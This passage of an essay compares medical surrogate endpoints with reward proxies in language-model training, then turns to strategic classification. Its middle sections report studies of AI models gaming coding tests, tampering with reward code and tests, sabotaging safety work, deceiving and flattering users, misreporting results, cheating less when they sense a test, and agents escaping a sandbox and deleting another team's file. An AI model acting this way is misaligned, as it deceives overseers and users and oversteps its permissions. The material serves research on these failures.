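NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) mentions one possible explanation, that Lp(a) is only a marker for something else that raises the risk. The genetic evidence would then be misleading, perhaps because the variants affect the disease by another route. Another possible explanation is that treatment came too late. The cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde, in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), contrasts having high Lp(a) from birth with lowering it at 60, when the arteries are already damaged. Gene variants change Lp(a) for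 life, while the drug changed it for about five years. High Lp(a) at 30 could cause a heart attack at 60 even if the level at 59 has little effect.

Late treatment does work for LDL, though. The evolocumab patients had a median age of 66, and statins help people who have already had a heart attack. So the "too late" explanation holds only if Lp(a) does its damage earlier or more slowly than LDL does.

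Before the full results were out, Moreira and colleagues suggested that pelacarsen might not have lowered Lp(a) enough. A 78% reduction makes that less likely, as does Castro's report that even the patients with the highest Lp(a) saw no benefit. But *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction* notes that genetic studies had suggested large absolute reductions would be needed, and some newer drugs lower Lp(a) by more than 90%. It is also possible that good treatment of LDL and blood pressure had left little risk for the drug to remove, or that only one component of the particle is harmful.

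Four more trials are under way. One, OCEAN(a)-PreEvent, tests a different drug in about 11,000 people who have never had a heart attack or stroke, so it should provide direct evidence on whether earlier treatment works. It should finish in 2031.

The Lp(a) test is still useful for selecting patients. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) urges everyone to have their level measured because it helps to estimate their risk. Castro advises lowering LDL even further in people with high Lp(a). A doctor can use one proxy, Lp(a), to find patients at risk and treat them by lowering another, LDL.

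### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to validate a surrogate with data from one trial. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list four criteria:

- The treatment has a significant effect on the surrogate.
- The treatment has a significant effect on the final outcome.
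- The surrogate has a significant impact on the final outcome.
- The treatment's effect on the final outcome runs entirely through the surrogate.

Researchers check the last criterion by fitting a regression that predicts the outcome from both the treatment and the surrogate. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, the treatment's coefficient should be zero.

A surrogate can pass these tests without causing anything. Suppose D is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the rest, F is a patient's fitness, and higher values of M and G are better:

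M = D + F and G = D + F

The drug and fitness affect M and G separately, and M does not affect G. But M equals G in every patient, so the regression has a coefficient of 1 for M and 0 for the drug. The data satisfy all four criteria, even though a second drug that raised only M would not improve anyone's health.

A surrogate that carries the drug's whole effect can also fail the regression test. Suppose M = D + F as before, but G = M + F, so the drug improves health only by raising M. Since F = M − D, the outcome is G = 2M − D. The regression therefore gives the drug a coefficient of −1, as if it directly harmed health.

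Fitness causes both errors because it affects M as well as G. Randomization makes the two groups equally fit on average, but researchers measure the surrogate after treatment. Among patients with M = 1, those on the drug have a fitness of 0 and those on placebo have a fitness of 1. Comparing patients with the same M therefore compares less fit patients on the drug with fitter ones on placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives this kind of confounding as the reason Prentice's test doesn't support causal claims.

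The second criterion also requires a trial that has already measured the final outcome, so the surrogate can save time only with later drugs, which may have different side effects. Bujkiewicz and colleagues say that validating a surrogate takes many trials. For each trial in turn, they hide the final result, predict it from that trial's surrogate and the other trials' data, and check the prediction. This is a better test because it checks whether drugs that move M more also move G more. It still depends on the new drug resembling the old ones. Statin trials, for example, would have given a favourable forecast for torcetrapib.

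### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, describe three ways it can arise.

A surrogate can mislead when the treatment also affects the outcome directly, in a way that opposes its effect through the surrogate. Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure is probably an example.

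In another case, confounding hides the surrogate's real effect. If a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, it is useless when the surrogate has no effect and harmful only when raising the surrogate is itself harmful. A harmful surrogate can look beneficial because healthier people have more of it. Beta-carotene may be an example. People with high blood levels of it had less lung cancer, partly because they ate more vegetables and smoked less. But in a Finnish trial of 29,000 male smokers, beta-carotene supplements increased lung cancer by 18%. The doses were much larger than anyone gets from vegetables, so the trial doesn't show that ordinary levels are harmful.

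In the remaining route, the patients whose surrogate improves are not the ones who would benefit from the improvement. Suppose 100 patients have an abnormal marker, and a drug affects their survival only by making the marker normal. A normal marker raises the risk of death from 10% to 15% for 60 low-risk patients and cuts it from 40% to 10% for the other 40, who are high-risk. The drug normalizes the marker in all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones.

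| Expected deaths | 60 low-risk patients | 40 high-risk patients | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's marker becomes normal | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Everybody's marker becomes normal | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Everybody takes the drug | 9 | 16 | 25 |

The marker is a cause of survival, and normalizing it in everyone would save nine lives. The drug normalizes it in 60% of patients but causes three additional deaths. Looking only at patients who took the drug would be even more misleading, since 15% of those with a normal marker die, compared with 40% of the others. The responders were at lower risk to begin with, but a doctor could easily conclude that the drug works whenever the marker responds.

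In this example, the drug affects survival only through the marker, yet the marker is still a misleading guide to survival. The no-bypass condition for a cause proxy relied on a unit of M having the same effect in every case. If the effect varies, the designer has to know in which cases the lever moves M, not just that M's average effect is good. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues therefore propose estimating the risk of the paradox separately for different kinds of patients.

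### From drugs to rewards

The same problem can arise when developers train a chatbot. Suppose longer explanations make answers to hard questions more useful and answers to easy ones less useful. If training lengthens only the answers to easy questions, the average answer becomes longer and less useful, even though lengthening every answer might have helped on average. Checking results separately for each kind of question would reveal this, just as checking them for each kind of patient would in a drug trial.

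Torcetrapib's failure also applies fairly directly to reward design. Evidence that a proxy works comes from particular interventions and may not apply to new ones. If a reward model improves answers under best-of-n sampling, that is only weak evidence that it will work for an agent that can edit files. Companies that run online experiments have the same problem when they use short-term measures, such as clicks, as surrogates for long-term ones.

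The biggest difference is that a training algorithm searches for ways to raise its proxy, while a drug's mechanism is fixed. Pelacarsen acts on one biological pathway, and would still act on that one if patients took it for another five years. A training algorithm, as in the earlier model with two levers, makes the most use of whatever raises the proxy most. No similar process makes a drug's side effects grow when they improve the surrogate. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure by a few points, and nothing in the trial selected for a larger increase.

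Drug companies screen large numbers of compounds and may pick one because it moves a surrogate strongly. This resembles best-of-n sampling, with compounds in place of answers, and it can favour a compound with a harmful side effect. But the compound stays the same throughout the final trial, so the trial tests the same treatment that doctors would later use. A policy that keeps training after its evaluation may learn ways to raise its reward that nobody tested.

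For these reasons, the failure rate of medical surrogates poorly predicts the failure rate of reward proxies. The trials do show that a proxy can fail badly even when nobody is gaming it. They are less informative about tampering, because a drug may distort a blood test by accident but cannot learn to distort it more effectively.

Medical researchers can also check a surrogate against deaths, which are hard to mistake for anything else. CAST exposed a bad surrogate this way. A developer who wants to check a reward model against the real quality of a chatbot's answers often has only another rating to use, and that rating may contain the same mistakes.

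## Which proxies have broken in language-model training?

Nearly all the rewards that have failed in language-model training are effect proxies, and the cases differ mainly in where the bypass joins the path from the goal to the reward. Programming is one of the few areas where a developer can check a reward against something close to the goal, because the goal is code that works and the developer can run the code on more tests than training used. In other areas, the only check may be another opinion.

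*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cases by what the model exploits. The model may exploit surface features of an answer, such as its length or tone. It may take a reasoning shortcut that a check of the final answer can't detect, or learn the judge's blind spots. Or it may interfere with the files, tools and tests around the task. The paper describes these as levels that models climb as they become more capable. The order is loose, since a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters learned to cheat on programming tests in the *Countdown-Code* experiment.

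### Passing the tests

The usual reward for code is the share of automatic tests that it passes. The intended path is

code → working program → passed tests → reward

and the bypass runs straight from the code to the passed tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, left this bypass open on purpose and watched models find it. They trained seven open models, including Qwen coders with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward came from an incomplete test harness (the program that runs the tests and records the results). A model could fool it in three ways: by faking the comparison between its answer and the right one, by ending the run early, or by changing the test configuration. The researchers also scored the code on a complete harness, which played no part in training.

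In the main experiment, the average score on the incomplete harness rose to 86%. The average on the complete harness peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the solutions were hacks, which the researchers defined as solutions that scored at least 80% on the incomplete harness and below 10% on the complete one.

The bypass caused only part of the decline. Between the honest phase and the hacking phase, the model also wrote more and more programs that only partly worked but passed without tricks, because the tests missed some cases. The gap these programs created is closer to ordinary measurement error.

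At regular intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model solutions and asked whether each one worked, whether the harness would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies. The model became noticeably better at judging correctness by about step 27, at predicting the harness by step 47, and at explaining how to fool it by step 103. Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Models that scored highly on these questions but hacked less than 5% of the time were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, so the scores were an earlier sign of hacking than the hack rate alone.

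The model's account of its own hacks also changed. Given a fixed set of example hacks, it described 82% as correct solutions at step 40. At step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong.

Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two of the three holes, hacking moved to the third, which accounted for 85–91% of the remaining hacks. When they switched to the complete harness, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain how to fool the old harness about as well as before. After 80 steps, they switched back to the old harness, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

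A better proxy therefore fixed the behaviour without removing what the model had learned. But all of these copies came from a model that already hacked, so the experiment didn't test what happens when training uses a good harness from the start.

### Finished models that still cheat

Other researchers have looked for the same behavior in finished models. These tests involve no further training, so they measure the effects of earlier training.

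METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and in 30.4% on another. The model could read its scoring code in the second set, which METR thought might explain the difference. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user would have wanted this kind of cheating, and it answered no each time.

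*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. No program can both follow the description and pass, so every pass is a bypass, and nobody has to judge which passes were honest. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on a version in which a single test was wrong. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made honest work harder. The pass rate depended heavily on the instructions, perhaps partly because a programmer who finds a test that disagrees with a description may reasonably wonder which is out of date.

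Cheating is harder to count without a trick like this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents an environment that was easy to cheat in and compared ways of catching them. Held-out tests added very little, probably in part because an honest program with a bug also fails them. A language model that read the solutions worked well in clear cases.

In cybersecurity tests, the agent must break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Obtaining the flag is supposed to be an effect of a successful break-in, but an agent may also find it in a published solution. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved the tasks without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

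Stern instructions, including a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test, much as hacking moved to the remaining loophole in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks, and most of them wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

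### Winning approval

When people's ratings supply the reward, the intended path is

answer → help for the user → user's impression → rating → reward

and flattery is a bypass that goes from the answer to the user's impression without helping anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

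OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial couldn't have shown whether the model was flattering people, because it relied on more or less the same approval that the model had learned to win.

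In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. The users rated the assistant immediately, before they could have found out.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users. Drug trials have a similar problem when a treatment's effect differs between patients, but here training taught the model to find the users it could harm.

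People may also approve of an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers under a time limit, before and after the model had trained on human preferences. After training, the answers were no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for programs. This happened without anyone telling the model to mislead people, because a wrong answer that looked right earned the same reward as a right one and was sometimes easier to produce.

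The GPT-4o case is the best evidence that this matters outside the laboratory, but it is only one case, and OpenAI is the only source for what went wrong. The two experiments have better controls, but one used simulated users and both used models that are weak by current standards.

### Changing the reward itself

An agent that rewrites its reward doesn't need the task at all. The path is simply

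action → stored reward → reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic researchers Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether milder cheating could lead a model to tamper with its own reward. They trained the model on a series of environments that it could exploit. In the first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could reach a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

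The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%). In seven of those, it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A model that hadn't been through the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts, so the series clearly raised the rate, though it remained low. Training the model not to flatter people reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

That curriculum was artificial, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) used coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The researchers picked environments they knew a model could cheat in, and first trained the model on documents describing the tricks so that it was more likely to discover them. The link between working code and passed tests failed again.

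Once the model had learned to cheat on tests, it also did other things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its replies included private reasoning about how to appear well-behaved. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts fixed its behaviour in chat, but not in agentic tasks.

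They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it cheated just as much. The proxy, the bypass and the reward were the same with and without this instruction, so we can predict the cheating from the diagram but not the other misbehaviour, which seems to depend on what the model takes its cheating to mean.

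Beigi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their much smaller models. The better a model had become at explaining how to fool the harness, the more often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This relationship explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints. But both quantities rose during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a comparison with and without the change in instructions.

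The damage can also reach other people's computers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In the earlier two-lever model, the harm per unit of use, c, would be far larger for this bypass than for a faked unit test.

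### Doing the right thing for the grader

A model can also aim at its reward without cheating. Suppose a grader rewards honesty, and a model is honest because the grader rewards it. The model behaves exactly as the developer wanted, and no test of that behaviour can distinguish it from a model that simply means to be honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

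Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering what the reward is for, and a reward-seeker might behave perfectly as long as its grader is good.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed its grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the leadership's.

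The conflict between the two authorities is essential. When the documents described only one authority's preference, models tended to assume the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints differed little in how they handled conflicts between users, leadership and European law, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

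They then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
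| Early | 24% | 40% |
| Late | 9% | 87% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. However, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour therefore changed because of the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. This is still reward-seeking, but the late checkpoint probably assumed from the start that its grader rewarded finishing the task.

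Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known habits. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its reward. On one feature of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the hacking one. With a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, says this fits Redwood's view of how well each model had learned the habit.

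Another check went less well. The researchers trained one model to please users, but it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They blame that model's training, because gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader to begin with. The method may also somewhat overstate how much models favour graders, but a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew during o3's training. The researchers looked for other explanations, such as better recall of the documents, and found none adequate.

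In some tasks, the late checkpoint put the grader's supposed preference above its developers', which bears on Alex Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't make a model put reward above doing the task. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4. These results count against the idea that trained models ignore reward, but they come from unreleased checkpoints without safety training. They also don't show that reward is such models' ultimate goal, because the method can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

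### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test for reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, for eight of the 20 models. The Claude and Grok figures are from InternetUA, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure is from both news reports.

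| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more as cheating than tricks that raise a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is cheating in the sense of doing something off-limits to finish a task, but it isn't clearly reward hacking.

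The table compares developers and shows little about change over time. The two Gemini 4 models cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so age may not be the only difference. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model on its standard set-up, as Højmark and colleagues note. OpenAI's models may have improved quickly since then, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks.

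If the drop is real, one explanation is that developers have improved the proxies by closing holes in their training environments. The experiment by Beigi and colleagues shows that this can work fast, but that the model may cheat again if another hole opens. Another possible explanation is better training. A model that has learned to pursue what the user wants should behave well on tasks it has never seen. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so the models can't have practised on them, which slightly favours this explanation.

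Or the models may have learned to recognize a test. The most direct evidence comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post based on a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative. In an environment built to tempt agents into cheating, peralice added one line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

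| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one nearly stopped cheating. Fable 5.2 did exploit a flawed scoring method on a public programming task that didn't look like a trap. In other runs it misreported numbers in its own solutions. peralice thought Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

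Without the added line, Fable 5.2 still cheated 23 points less than Fable 5.1, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on it. That part could be genuine, or the newer model may sometimes have guessed that it was in a test. The line is also ambiguous, because a model that wants to do what people intend might read it as a hint that they would object to shortcuts, just as models in the Apollo and OpenAI study took one authority's preference as a clue to another's. Testing two copies of Fable 5.2, one believing that graders reward honesty and users want results and the other believing the reverse, would give a clearer answer.

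So far, fitting behaviour to the test looks like part of the explanation for only one model in one environment. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate, Gray Swan's figures don't favour any of the three explanations. Rates also vary so much between tests that a single rate means little. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and in about 30% of runs on the unfinished benchmark that peralice is helping to build.

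### A one-sided record

Test results, flags and ratings are all effects of the outcome the developer wants. Step-by-step rewards and length bias come closest to being exceptions, but they also reached the trainer through a network's scores.

We can't tell from these cases whether effect proxies are more fragile than the other two kinds. If 95% of the rewards in use were effect proxies, about 95% of failures would involve them even if causal position made no difference. Developers choose effect proxies because test results and ratings are easy to collect once the model has produced something, and because rewarding causes would require knowing how good answers come about.

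The record is also one-sided because researchers went looking for failures. Beigi and colleagues left holes in their harness, MacDiarmid and colleagues chose environments that they knew to be vulnerable, and nobody can pass *ImpossibleBench* honestly. The high rates in these studies show what can happen when a bypass is available and earns reward, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong.

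User reports don't supply that estimate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and its automatic labels mark 328 as flattery, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, many come from programming communities, and there is no count of sessions without problems.

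We can learn more from these cases about how effect proxies differ from one another. Beigi and colleagues used the share of passed tests as the reward throughout their experiment. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3% when they closed the loopholes, then rose above 25% when they reopened them. GPT-5 cheated often when it could see the tests and hardly ever when it couldn't. In both comparisons, the proxy's causal position stayed the same, but the amount of cheating changed with the ways the model could raise its score.

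## How can a designer find out a proxy's position?

The owner of the plumbing firm has a spreadsheet but no causal graph. She can sometimes work out what causes what from the order of events, from other variables, or by changing something and watching what happens.

### Why correlations can't settle it

The three linear models from earlier produce exactly the same data on M and G, and the same problem arises with variables that aren't normal. One can reproduce any joint distribution of M and G by drawing M first and then G given M, by drawing G first and then M given G, or by letting a third variable determine both. Some version of each structure therefore fits any data on M and G perfectly.

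If a designer can assume that the relationship between two variables is linear and the noise isn't normal, the data can help show which variable causes the other, because the noise usually looks independent of the input in only one direction. But a hidden shared cause can invalidate this test, and data on the two variables alone can't rule one out.

### What breaks the tie

Time order can rule out a causal arrow, because an intervention can't change anything that happened before it began. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives an example from a job-training experiment with 445 people. The programme ran in 1976 and 1977 and raised 1978 earnings by about $1,794. The study used 1975 earnings as a deliberately bad proxy, and the resulting estimate missed 92% of the effect. The dates alone are enough to reject this proxy, but a statistical check rejected it in only 12% to 37% of trials,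 depending on how many of the 1978 earnings it could use.

Time order can rule out a causal arrow but can't establish one. A plumber's school grade came before this year's repairs, so the repairs didn't cause it. The grade could still cause good repairs or merely share a cause with them.

A third variable can further narrow down a proxy's possible positions. In the plumbing example, practice correlates with ratings at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and with grades at zero. If the owner knows that practice improves repairs, she can infer that grades are not an effect of quality, since an effect of quality should also correlate with practice. Ratings correlate with practice, so they are probably an effect of quality. This second inference fails if practice affects ratings in another way, for example because experienced plumbers are better at chatting to customers.

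An experiment is the most direct way to find a proxy's position. M is a cause proxy if raising it alone raises G, and an effect proxy if raising G alone raises M. If neither affects the other, their correlation has another source. Designers can seldom change M or G alone, but they can usually randomize a lever, such as a training course, and measure the resulting ΔM and ΔG. These measurements may be all they need to choose a reward.

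### Gaming and improvement

Publishing a score is itself an intervention, because people change what they do once they know what counts. Computer scientists call the study of this strategic classification. Some responses are what the scorer wants, as when a student studies for an exam, but early work treated every response as cheating and looked for scoring rules that could resist it.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by what happens to the goal:

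improvement = average G after people respond to the rule − average G before

A rule encourages improvement if this number is positive, and gaming if it is zero or negative. Their example is a software company that scores job applicants partly on their open-source contributions. The rule produces better programmers if contributing improves people's skills, but it only produces more contributions if good programmers just tend to contribute more.

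An effect proxy can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to raise it involves raising the goal. Suppose that raising a score by 1 takes a person 0.625 units of effort if they work on the score alone, but only 0.5 if they also raise their skill by half a unit, perhaps because skilled people can prepare for the test more easily. That person will then improve their skill, even though the rule rewards only the score. Miller and colleagues prove a general version of this, so checking whether a rule uses only causes is not a reliable test for gaming.

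### Which effort can a score reward?

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a student with limited time. An hour of studying adds 2 points each to the test and the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework only.

The student cheats if only the test counts and copies if only the homework counts. But if each counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If each additional hour of an activity adds as much as the first, studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade. Each mark is an effect proxy with an effective bypass, but combining them works because neither bypass raises both marks.

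If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, this would no longer help. The student could earn the same marks as an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and have 12 minutes left over. Then no grading scheme in which higher marks always help could persuade the student to study at all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. An evaluator can encourage a given mix of activities unless people could swap part of it for activities that take less total effort and still do at least as well on every measure. If some rule that rewards higher marks can encourage the mix, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

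The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity adds to each mark. A teacher may have a fair idea of this, but a developer training a language model would need to know every bypass in advance. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies the added complication that the people being scored may know only part of the scoring rule or the causal graph.

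### A machine for designing incentives

Miller and colleagues prove that any method for designing scoring rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causal structure. Such a method would take data on a population and on how hard each feature is to change, then either return a rule that encourages improvement or report that none exists.

The proof starts with a graph that shows the links between variables but not their directions. To find the direction of a link between A and B, the user calls B the goal and tells the machine that people can change A freely but can't change anything else. If A causes B, some rule will get people to change A in a way that improves B, so the machine returns a rule. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, so the machine reports failure. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every link.

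Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as finding the direction of causal arrows, which observational data can't always determine. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. This fails if, for example, the cause only makes the effect more variable. The proof also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the others, so it doesn't cover the harder problem of common-cause proxies whose shared cause is unmeasured.

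Miller and colleagues say their theorems add no barrier beyond the usual difficulty of causal inference, and so are "not hardness results per se". The theorems rule out a general method that works from observational data alone. This matters less for a teacher who already knows that studying causes learning, or for a designer who can run experiments.

### Using scores as experiments

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, show how a designer can find a good rule by trying several. In their model, each action that people can take changes one or more features, and the designer can't see all of these features. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the cost of an action grows with its square. The average outcome is then a linear function of the weights in the score:

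average outcome = baseline + v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_d w_d

Here w₁ is the weight on the first visible feature, and v₁ is how much a unit of reward for that feature changes the outcome, including the effects of everything people do in response. The designer first publishes a score that rewards nothing, to measure the baseline outcome. In each later round, the designer rewards one feature alone, and the change in the average outcome from the baseline gives that feature's v. After d + 1 rounds, the designer sets the weights in proportion to the v's. With enough people in each round, this rule is almost as good as the best rule whose weights have the same overall size. The designer doesn't need to know what actions people took or which features were hidden.

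In their example, a car insurer can see whether customers own their car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. People who buy a car drive more carefully to protect it. Those who learn to ride a motorcycle understand motorcyclists better, but they also become thrill-seekers. The table gives the effects, using the example's numbers.

| Rewarded feature | Its own effect on safety | Response to the reward | Total change in safety |
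|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | Buy a car and drive more carefully | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | Nothing that affects safety | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | +1 | Learn to ride and drive less carefully | −1 |

The best rule rewards car ownership and penalizes motorcycle licences half as strongly. Of the three features, only the licence itself makes drivers safer, so an insurer who rewarded only causes of safety would reward the licence and increase accidents. Car ownership is a common-cause proxy, because buying a car leads both to owning one and to driving carefully. Driving a minivan predicts safety because many minivan drivers are parents, so it may help the insurer set accurate prices, but rewarding it doesn't make drivers safer.

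Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome has to arrive fairly soon after the score, that the method needs new people in every round, and that scores are less accurate while the designer is experimenting. Testing the rules on separate groups simultaneously would be faster, but the conclusions would still depend on the linear model. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses changes in the scoring rule in a related way, as a third variable to help identify which features affect the outcome.

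### When the outcome takes years

An experiment is of little use to a designer who must wait a decade for the result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by combining two datasets. One comes from an experiment and includes people's treatment and short-term results. The other includes short-term and long-term results but not treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how to predict the long-term result from the short-term ones. They then calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compare its average in the treated and untreated groups.

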